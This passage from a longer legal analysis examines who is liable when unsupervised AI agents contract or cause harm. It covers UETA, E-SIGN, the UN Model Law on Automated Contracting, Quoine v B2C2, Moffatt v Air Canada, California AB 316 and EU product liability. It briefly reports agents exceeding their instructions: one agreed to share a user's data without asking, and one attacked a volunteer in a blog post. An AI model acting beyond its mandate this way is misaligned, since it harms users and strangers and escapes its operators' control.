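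The threat is more serious for established editors, who have a reputation to lose, as professional kernel developers do. Only administrators may run bots with administrator powers, so the people running the bots that could do the most damage also have the most standing to lose.

OpenAI has far more money than any editor, and the foundation has publicly named it. An OpenAI spokesman told Reuters that the company appreciated the findings and was working with the foundation to review them. The foundation called on AI companies to take more responsibility for monitoring their agents. Wikipedia's sanctions give OpenAI little reason to comply, because a company that never asked for an account loses nothing when an administrator blocks one.

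## United States electronic-agent law: the machine's act is its user's act

Wikipedia can block an account and a software project can reject a patch, but a court can order an operator to pay. American law settled more than 25 years ago that when a program makes a contract, the person using the program has made it, even if they didn't review it or know about it at the time.

### The two statutes

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers from every state that drafts model legislation, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The exception is New York, whose own statute uses a definition of electronic signature that matches the federal one, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The drafters wanted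 to remove legal obstacles to electronic business, such as more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep cancelled cheques. They did not change general contract law.

Under UETA, an electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". This is close to a definition of unsupervised deployment. The drafters were thinking of an online bookshop that takes and confirms orders automatically, and of a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. If an employee of the supplier checks each order, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the Act still applies.

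Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Contracts normally require intention, and the drafters explained in the Act's official comments that here it "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The section establishes only that a contract can exist, and ordinary contract law still determines its terms.

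Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". In the comment, the drafters explained that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, so nobody can attribute a record to the machine itself. They gave three examples in which the order is legally the buyer's act: the buyer types their name on an emailed purchase order, an authorised employee types it for them, or the buyer's computer issues the order automatically when stock runs low. A party can use any kind of evidence to prove attribution, including passwords and encryption keys.

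The comment refers to the person "operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were usually the same business. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another may write the surrounding software, and the operator may supply a single sentence of instructions. The drafters wrote in the Act's introduction that a machine's actions bind its user, which suggests that the operator is the one bound.

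Congress followed in June 2000 with the E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*), under which no one can defeat a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define that phrase. *The Load Bearing Word*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, traces the missing definition to a Senate report on an earlier bill, which treated attribution as a matter for existing common law. States that adopt UETA can apply it in place of E-SIGN's general rules, so UETA's section 9 usually governs attribution.

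Under the U.S. Code's definition, an electronic agent acts without review "at the time of the action or response". An operator who reads the agent's log the next morning was therefore still using an electronic agent overnight.

### Mistakes by people and mistakes by machines

Section 10 of UETA protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's order form can cancel if the shop's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The shop can avoid this risk by adding a confirmation screen, but it cannot remove the customer's right through its terms and conditions.

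The protection does not cover the machine's own errors. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that exceeds its instructions and leaves its user paying for 100 self-heating mugs of matcha tea. In their comments, UETA's drafters classed an electronic agent's mistake as a "system error", which falls outside the special right to cancel. A user who mistyped the quantity in the instruction has a better argument, because a person made that mistake, but they made it while dealing with their own agent, not the shop's.

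If the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that side can escape the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the tea buyer must rely on the general law of mistake. When only one side was mistaken, that side can sometimes get out of the contract, for example if the other side had reason to know about the mistake and the mistaken side did not bear the risk of it. A shop that receives an order for 100 mugs from a private address might have reason to suspect a mistake. But a court may decide that an operator who chose not to check the agent's orders took on the risk. Unlike the later UN model law, UETA has no separate rule for an act that nobody expected.

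### Why an electronic agent is not an agent

The term "electronic agent" is misleading, because agency law does not apply between a program and its user. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control, as employees and estate agents do. A program is not a legal person and can't agree to anything, so it can't be an agent in this sense.

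An electronic agent is a tool. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The drafters of UETA took the same view. They reasoned that people answer for the results of their tools because a tool has "no independent volition of its own".

Treating the machine's act as its user's act can leave the user worse off than an employer. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm caused by an employee who was on a "frolic" of their own, such as a delivery driver who crashes the van on a personal trip. As DeMott explains, a malfunctioning program is not like that employee, even if it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The user therefore cannot raise the same defense.

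The second difference concerns authority. A seller dealing with a human intermediary has to prove actual authority or a reasonable belief in it, traceable to something the company did, whereas a seller dealing with a program mainly has to prove whose program it was. DeMott describes a man who bought scrap railway cars using an email address at a company called Recovery Express, where he had no formal position. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The court ruled that giving someone an email address does not by itself suggest that they can commit the company to buying railway cars. The case would still matter if an employee ran an agent from a work email account, because a court would then have to decide whether the employee could bind the employer.

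The tool theory has a clear advantage over agency law in deterrence. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, is one of the main attempts to apply agency law to AI. It distinguishes AI agents from mere tools because they carry out longer and more open-ended work. But under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal exercises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an operator could therefore avoid liability by failing to control the agent. Treating the agent as a tool removes that incentive.

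### The computer that reinstated a policy

The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit used similar reasoning in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), 27 years before UETA. Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had let his car insurance lapse. At about 12:45am on 4 October 1969, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to renew the policy, then told State Farm's local representative about the accident. The representative forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

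State Farm's computer processed the cheque and issued a notice reinstating Bockhorst's policy from 12:01am on the day of the accident, 44 minutes before it happened. More than a month later, the company told him that he was not covered. In court, it argued that it had never intentionally given up its right to refuse cover, because the reinstatement was the unavoidable output of an unimaginative machine.

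The judges held State Farm to the policy. They wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." They blamed the result on employees who had failed to give the computer the relevant facts, and saw no reason for machine processing to change the company's responsibility for that failure.

The decision is a good precedent against using a computer as an excuse, but it is weaker support for binding someone to an AI agent's unexpected choice. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident by 6 October, four days before the company mailed the notice, and the court attributed their knowledge to the company. The judges also assumed that a computer acts only on the information and directions its programmers give it. But the operator of an agent running overnight may know nothing about a particular deal, and the deal may not follow from any instruction a programmer wrote.

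### An agent signs off for its operator

Suppose an operator tells an agent to find bugs in the Linux kernel and send fixes, and gives it no other instructions. The agent emails a patch ending in a "Signed-off-by" line with the operator's name and address. The operator has never heard of the Developer Certificate of Origin and didn't know the agent would add the line. A company later recognises its private code in the patch, and a maintainer wants to hold the operator to the certificate.

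UETA applies only to transactions, which it defines as actions between two or more persons relating to business, commercial or governmental affairs. The drafters wanted courts to read this broadly. If Alice sells Bob her car for $2,000 through an auction site, the Act applies even though both are ordinary consumers. A patch that a chipmaker's employee sends to make the company's hardware work with Linux is plainly commercial, but a hobbyist's free bug fix is harder to classify.

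E-SIGN may help the maintainer because the transactions it covers include licensing intangible property, and contributors license their code to the kernel's users. But a fix written entirely by an agent probably has no copyright in the United States, so there may be no property to license. A court could still find a transaction in the dealings between contributor and project, most easily if one of them was acting for a business.

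Both sides must also have agreed to deal electronically. UETA does not require this agreement to be in writing, and courts can infer it from conduct, such as ordering a book from a website. Kernel maintainers accept patches by email, and this operator told software to send some, so this condition is easy to meet. Although the maintainers object to machines signing, they still agree to deal by email.

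The hardest question is whether the sign-off line counts as an electronic signature. Any symbol, including a typed name, can be one if it is attached to or associated with a record and a person executed or adopted it "with the intent to sign the record". The sign-off line is attached to the patch, but the agent is not a person, and the operator didn't know the line existed. The National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent* stresses that the signer must specifically intend the electronic action to be a signature, and that the party seeking to enforce an agreement must prove it.

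The maintainer's best reply is the drafters' example of a computer that orders stock. The drafters attributed both the order and the signature to the buyer, who had looked at neither, and they thought that intention could come from the way a person programs and uses a machine. But a business that programs its computer to put its name on purchase orders has decided to sign them. The operator here only told the agent to find bugs and send fixes, so the signature probably fails. An instruction to follow all the project's submission rules would be better evidence of intent, as would switching on Git's automatic sign-off option. An operator who later learned about the sign-off line and told the maintainers that it stood would probably have adopted it.

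The patch itself is much easier to attribute. Section 9 does not depend on a signature, and the operator's agent sent the email, so the email was the operator's act. The maintainer could prove this with account records or the operator's own admission. The operator therefore submitted the code, but may not have certified anything about it. Even if a court accepted the signature, the certificate contains no promise to pay, so the maintainer would need another legal basis to recover a loss.

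According to the kernel's documentation, only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. This is partly right under American electronic-signature law. A program cannot be the signer, but a line that a program typed can be its user's signature if the user intended to sign that way. The signer also doesn't have to be human, since a company counts as a person.

The kernel's statement makes more sense as a project rule. UETA lets parties change the effect of most of its provisions by agreement, and a project can refuse any certificate it likes. The rule may even weaken the maintainer's case, because the effect of a signature depends on the surrounding circumstances, and a maintainer who knew that an agent had typed the line would also know that the project did not accept it. The kernel's maintainers want a person to review contributions, whereas UETA's drafters wanted deals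 to be valid even when nobody had reviewed them.

### Rules for predictable programs

The drafters of UETA assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, but they foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and writing new instructions for themselves. They left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent in light of those abilities. According to TinyFish, a 1999 memorandum to the drafters had proposed treating an agent's operations as its user's acts while keeping defences for malfunction, hijacking, lack of authority and "unpredictable operation". The finished Act does not list these defences, though a user could still make some of the same arguments under the law of mistake or by disputing whose act it was.

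James Toomey, who teaches contract law at Iowa, rejects the idea that machines can make enforceable contracts on their own. Hoffman summarises his argument in *Agentic...Zombies?*. If one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies that it has a deal, an observer would think they had agreed, but Toomey argues that neither was trying to communicate anything. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, concern beings with mental states. He would enforce a deal only where people had agreed to be bound by a program's output.

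Hoffman accepts much of the theory but thinks the example is too easy, because real agents act for someone. He imagines a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that makes the company cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. The company authorised the agent but not the clause, and by keeping the goods it may have approved terms that no one there has read. Hoffman also warns that if "my agent did it" became a defence, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents did.

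Hoffman's argument is stronger under American statutes. Section 14 expressly allows contracts that no individual knew about, and the supplier who shipped the goods relied on the deal. But Toomey's point explains why the statutes need a person to whom the machine's act can be attributed, since there would be no one to bind if nobody were using either language model.

A narrower objection concerns decisions that a user never delegated. TinyFish describes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent concluded that it also needed to share the user's data for personalised advertising, and agreed to this without asking anyone. An intention to share data is much harder to find in the user's instruction than an intention to subscribe.

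In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the trades should be undone for mistake, the court looked at what the programmers knew. It limited this reasoning to deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. Knowing what the programmer thought would reveal little about why an agent built on a language model accepted a particular price.

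Some scholars would give up the tool theory. An article in Communications of the ACM proposed treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as the legal agents of their users, arguing that this would protect users and the people they deal with. Users could then limit an agent's authority and perhaps escape deals that exceeded those limits. But a shop that could not see the limits would bear the loss. A Jotwell review of Kolt's article also notes how fine the line between a tool and an actor may be, which is a practical problem if large sums depend on it.

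Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, examines legal status, the validity of contracts and unexpected outputs, and concludes that existing contract law is flexible enough for all three. That seems right about whether contracts can exist and whom they bind, because neither UETA's definition of an electronic agent nor its rule on attribution requires the program to be predictable. The conclusion is less convincing as a guide to outcomes, because knowing that the law is flexible does little to help an operator predict whether a court would undo the order for matcha tea. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* predicts costly and inconsistent decisions for this reason. The organisation has an interest in that prediction because it provides arbitration and wants to help build the alternative, but the law does leave such questions unanswered.

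### Courts and reformers in 2026

Courts have had few chances to apply these statutes to AI agents. The best-known recent decision, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned a different law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses certain computers without permission. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction over Perplexity's AI assistant, which navigates Amazon's website for users, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in August 2026. ZwillGen, a law firm, quotes the court as saying that the assistant, no matter how advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."

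If the assistant was a tool, someone else must have accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court thought it was the user, because the user's browser had sent the requests and Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's. UETA's drafters likewise attributed the machine's act to its user. The court's reasoning also shows that the tool theory can protect the company that makes the tool.

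The ruling is less useful for agents that run alone. The opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes an assistant that "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user for direction. Some coding agents run on their provider's servers while the operator's laptop is closed, so the provider's machines do contact other people's systems. A court could rule differently on such agents. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that Judge John Hinderaker warned about stretching a 1986 statute to cover AI agents, and that the ruling left contract and tort claims open.

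A Canadian tribunal considered a more direct attempt to blame the machine in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, Air Canada's defence was that the chatbot had a legal identity of its own and should answer for what it told customers. The tribunal disagreed, regarding the chatbot as just another part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay. The decision does not bind American courts, and it concerned bad advice rather than a contract formed by the chatbot, but American judges would probably reject the same argument.

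Nobody seems to be rewriting UETA. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted it, announced seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*, none of them on electronic agents. Only one committee on its list of study committees has artificial intelligence as its main subject, and it is studying use by state governments. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) shows that the acts approved in July deal with other subjects. At the federal level, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that the proposed AI AGENT Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify technical standards for authenticating agents to online platforms. Those standards would help to show who sent an agent, which the 1999 and 2000 statutes leave to the evidence in each case.

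### Known and unknown users

These rules give an identifiable user a good reason to supervise. Suppose an agent that buys office supplies makes $1,000 of unwanted purchases a month, and a review costing $400 would catch half of them. The sellers have the user's payment details, so they can almost certainly identify the user, and they have usually taken the money already, so no one has to sue. The user cannot get the money back merely by saying that no person saw the orders, so the review saves $500 and is worth its $400 cost.

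Attribution makes a sanction more likely only once an anonymous operator has been found, so it does little to deter someone who does not expect to be found. UETA's drafters recognised this difficulty in their comment on people who click "I agree" anonymously, saying they expected "issues of proof" to be paramount. Section 9 lets a court use any evidence that links a record to a person, but does not require anyone to create or keep that evidence.

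The statutes also do not address much of the harm that an unsupervised agent can cause. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was a blog post, not a transaction, so neither UETA nor E-SIGN would have applied even if the agent's operator had been known. Victims of such attacks have to rely on tort law.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes closing the gap by requiring every agent to be registered to a responsible legal person before it can transact. A shop could then refuse an unregistered agent, much as a bank refuses a customer without identification. But the requirement would cover only "material economic conduct", so it might never apply to an agent that gives away bug fixes or publishes a blog.

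## The UN model law on automated contracting: who bears an unexpected act

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws for states to adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting treats a machine's act as the act of the person using it, as the American statutes do. It also has an optional article, which those statutes lack, that lets the person avoid being bound by some acts they could not reasonably have expected.

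### Status and definition

The commission adopted the text by consensus in July 2024. On 4 December the General Assembly passed a resolution, without a vote, recommending it to all states (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2026) publishes a table of the states that have enacted its model laws, and the version of 1 September has no column for this one. A state could have enacted it without reporting it, because the General Assembly only invited states to report back. But the new law is far behind UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce, which more than 90 states had enacted by the time the new text appeared. The Commonwealth's own model law may help, since it is meant to make it easier for member states to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital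 Trade*.

The law defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". In its Guide to Enactment, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the word "necessary" keeps a system within the definition even if somebody oversees it. The definition expressly covers non-deterministic systems, such as agents built on language models, as well as deterministic ones. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that a machine has a will of its own.

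### Whose act it is

Under Article 7, a court first follows any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing automated acts. The procedure might be in a framework contract between a buyer and a supplier, or in the rules of an online marketplace that both have accepted. It might provide, for instance, that any order sent with a company's access key counts as that company's order.

If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, a court attributes the act to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL intends this to be the person with the strongest link to the act. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and how the parties usually deal with each other. The user doesn't have to know what the system did at each step. UNCITRAL calls a software company that hosts the system for customers its operator,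 and such a company is not automatically the user. The person who sets an AI agent running would normally be the user. The article leaves agency law in place for employees who start an AI agent on a company's behalf.

The article's third paragraph prevents anyone from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The last paragraph leaves the legal consequences to other rules, so a court that has attributed an order to a company must still decide whether the company has to pay for it.

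### When the other side may not rely on the act

UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does, but Article 8 makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an act of the system if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the business did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule. The article's second paragraph preserves other remedies, such as those under the ordinary law of mistake.

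The test of what the user could have expected is objective. A court considers the type of transaction, the customs of the trade and perhaps any information the user had about how the system works. Operators are therefore no better off for never having considered what their agents might do. The article covers programming errors, faulty transmission, interference by outsiders and unexpected actions by a model. It does not cover a person's typing mistake on a website, which UNCITRAL had already dealt with in a 2005 convention.

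The drafters put all of Article 8 in square brackets to show that states may leave it out. They thought that existing law could handle unexpected acts and that a special rule might interfere with it, but they kept the article for states that might find it useful. The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same law to a contract whether people or machines made it.

### An order at a hundred times the price

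Suppose a small manufacturer tells its AI purchasing agent to keep 100 temperature sensors in stock. They normally cost $5 each. The agent finds a supplier's listing at $500 each and orders 100, for $50,000 instead of the usual $500. The two companies have no agreement about automated orders.

Article 7 attributes the order to the manufacturer, even though nobody there knew about it. Under Article 8, the supplier probably can't enforce it. Few buyers would expect an agent to pay a hundred times the market price, and a supplier in the trade should realise that this buyer didn't mean to. Article 8 doesn't require actual knowledge, so even if the supplier's own computer accepted the order and no employee saw it, the manufacturer can argue that a reasonable supplier would have known. If the manufacturer had already paid, it would need other law to recover the money, because Article 8 has no rule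 on refunds.

Small changes to the facts can reverse the result:

| The agent's order | Could the buyer have expected it? | Should the supplier have realised that the buyer didn't expect it? | May the supplier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sensors at $500 each | No | Yes | No |
| 100 sensors at $7.50 each | Probably | No | Yes |
| 10,000 sensors at $5 each, from a new customer | No | Probably not | Probably |
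| 100 sensors at $500 each, after the agent has twice overpaid this much elsewhere | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

One suggestion during the drafting was to treat an act as unexpected only if the user, knowing about it beforehand, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. Paying $7.50 for a $5 sensor might not meet that standard. The order for 10,000 sensors costs as much as the one at $500 each, but a supplier who has never dealt with the manufacturer has little reason to question it. In the last row, the supplier can hold the manufacturer to an equally absurd price because the manufacturer has had fair warning about its agent.

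### The trades in Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) involved an even larger price error. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using software that needed very little human attention. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. That program had been the main source of orders on the exchange, so orders began to run out over the next few days. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether with their bitcoin at the best price available.

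The best price available came from B2C2. Its software normally based prices on other orders on the exchange. When there were too few, it used a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the software charged the two customers about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible.

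Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. Four of the five judges disagreed. They thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Both programs had worked as their programmers designed them to.

The majority added that even the right kind of mistake would not have been enough, because B2C2 didn't know about it. They asked whether Boonen, as the programmer, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They also considered anything he or anyone else running the software learned before the trades. A trader who notices a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it can therefore still lose. But the majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software working and to protect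 B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine a message about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought this showed only what Boonen knew after the trades, but Mance thought it showed that any human who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental error. *Algorithmic Contracts* summarises his test as whether the error would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances, whenever it occurred. He limited the test to cases where undoing the contract would not harm innocent third parties.

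The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, which matters when programs resell what they buy within minutes. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But under this approach, a more careful programmer might have put B2C2 in a worse position. The trial judge found that Boonen had not thought in any detail about how a trade at his fallback price might come about, and this helped the company.

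### The same trades under Article 8

Quoine would have had a better chance under Article 8, because it would not have had to show a mistake about a term or an intention to exploit one. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, so the argument would have been about what B2C2 should have known.

The article doesn't specify the moment from which a court should judge this. If the court imagines a reasonable trader watching the trades as they happened, B2C2 loses, as it would have under Mance's test. If the court asks what B2C2 could have known around midnight with nobody watching, B2C2 may well win. During the drafting, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when a machine acts for them, but left this to judges. B2C2 could also have argued that the exchange's term on irreversible orders was an agreement to exclude Article 8, because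 traders can make such agreements by accepting a platform's rules.

### Draft terms for businesses

Businesses can write similar rules into their own contracts without waiting for legislatures. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft suitable terms by March 2027. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) presents the terms for deals between businesses. It is the seventh version of a working draft, dated 28 May, and the institute's governing bodies had not yet approved it.

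Under the basic term, each business bears the legal effects of what its automated system does. The parties then choose among four options for unexpected outcomes. The most generous simply releases the business that used the system. Another lets that business object promptly, after which both sides review the act and may agree to release the business. The other two release the business but require prompt notice. One of these also lets the business keep an unexpected deal it likes, and the other holds it to the deal if it doesn't give notice in time.

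The parties can also choose whether to define an unexpected act by the limits in their contract, by what they could reasonably expect, or by the user's settings. Suppose the manufacturer had told its agent to pay no more than $10 a sensor, in line with its contract with the supplier, and the agent paid $11. If the contract defines an unexpected act by the user's settings and releases the user automatically, the manufacturer owes nothing, even if the supplier could not have known about the limit. Article 8 would protect that supplier. If the contract requires prompt notice, the manufacturer at least has to check its agent's orders soon after they go out.

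The draft is much stricter about systems that the parties have not approved. Under one version, a business that uses such a system must accept everything the system does, compensate the other side for any losses, and give up the right to argue that an act was unexpected. This gives the business a good reason not to connect an untested agent to its purchasing account.

### What the model law leaves to other rules

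In *From Code to Consent*, Kern argues that differences between national laws hinder the use of AI in cross-border trade. Because Article 8 is optional, it won't remove those differences. If the manufacturer's country enacts the article and the supplier's doesn't, the two companies could still argue over which law governs the $50,000 order.

The model law also applies only to forming and performing contracts, so, like the American statutes, it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh. UNCITRAL suggests that states could use the model law's concepts in other areas of law, but the model law provides no rules for those areas. Even between the parties to a contract, other law determines who must pay damages and whether an agent's user can recover anything from the company that supplied the agent.

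The law also does not help anyone find the user. UNCITRAL treats attributing an act to a person instead of a machine as separate from checking that a message really came from the person it names, and Article 7 does not cover such checks. The drafters considered requiring people to disclose information about their systems, such as who deployed them, but left this to other laws. They also dropped a proposed duty for operators to ensure that their automated systems comply with the law. Article 10 sets a more modest rule that nobody escapes the consequences of breaking the law solely because they used an automated system.

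### Who has a reason to check

Article 8 can weaken the incentive that attribution gives an identifiable business to supervise its agent. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has a 1% chance each month of paying $50,000 for $500 worth of sensors, and a $400 monthly review would prevent it. If the manufacturer must always pay, its expected loss without the review is $495 a month, so the review is worthwhile. If Article 8 would release it from four such orders in five, the expected loss falls to $99, which is less than the review costs, so the manufacturer skips it.

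Without Article 8, a supplier would profit from staying quiet about an order at a hundred times the market price, even though it can program its computer to flag such orders. Users still bear plausible errors that a supplier can't easily recognise, such as an order for 10,000 sensors they didn't need. The article also doesn't protect users who know that their agent makes a particular kind of mistake and do nothing about it.

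As under the American statutes, attribution does little to deter an operator who orders on credit under a false name. The model law does not change what an operator stands to lose unless a state enacts it or businesses copy its rules into their contracts.

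## Harm to strangers: California's bar on the autonomy defence and the European product liability rules

The American statutes and the UN model law settle disputes between people who chose to deal with each other, but most people an unsupervised agent can harm never dealt with its operator. A volunteer whom an agent attacks on a blog, or a family whose photographs it deletes, has to rely on tort law, which makes people pay for wrongful harm. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

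An operator can dispute any of these points, but since January 2026 California has barred the defence that the agent acted by itself. The European Union is instead making commercial software manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm even if they were not at fault.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the usual example of a company blaming its machine, though the airline may never have made the argument so directly. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member, wrote that Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline didn't explain why. Rivers inferred that it was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission".

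Jake Moffatt still had to prove negligence. Rivers found that the airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, that it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The decision supports a common-sense conclusion but has little authority beyond that. It came from a small-claims tribunal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The duty of care also arose from a commercial relationship, which a stranger would not have with an agent's operator.

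### What California's statute forbids

Assembly Bill 316 added a section to California's Civil Code that limits how defendants can respond to claims of harm by AI. As reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute defines AI broadly enough to include any agent built on a language model. The three verbs cover the company that trained the model, the programmer who built an agent around it, and the operator who started the agent.

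Business groups worried that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) quotes the trade association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce, which wanted defendants to remain able to present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the fault of others. Senators amended the bill that September to clarify what defendants could still present, according to a floor analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text allows all three kinds of evidence and any other affirmative defence.

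One of those other defences is assumption of risk, under which people who knowingly accept a danger can't sue if it harms them. Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, argues against applying it to harm from AI, after others had suggested it as a defence for developers. It is unlikely to defeat a stranger's claim, because someone who has never heard of an agent cannot have accepted its risks.

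The permission to argue about foreseeability is more important. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis from before the amendment, quotes another committee's view that defendants might claim their AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose." The amended statute seems to allow that contention after all. An operator may not argue that the agent was responsible instead, but may still argue that nobody could have expected an agent to act as it did, and a judge will have to distinguish the two arguments.

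The same committee wondered whether the owners of rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers sometimes can about employees. The statute probably rules this out, since the claim amounts to saying that the AI acted autonomously.

TechNet also warned of strict liability. The committee answered that the bill didn't change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that no one appeared to have used in California. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim.

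Even if the autonomy defence would have failed anyway, the statute saves plaintiffs in California the time and money needed to defeat it in court. One of the bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, told the Assembly committee that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner store. Courts elsewhere have rejected arguments similar to the autonomy defence without such a statute. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a federal case in New York in which officials had used a chatbot to classify grants without meaningful human review, and the court refused to let the government blame the software.

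There is no well-known decision applying the section. That is unsurprising after eleven months, and California's trial courts do not usually publish their rulings.

### Software as a product in Europe

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even without proof of fault, but it was unclear whether this included software. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly lists software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, this applies whether people install the software or use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

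The Directive applies to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. An older product can come under the new rules if an update or an AI system's own continued learning changes it substantially. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, which member states have until 9 December to pass. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post for small software businesses.

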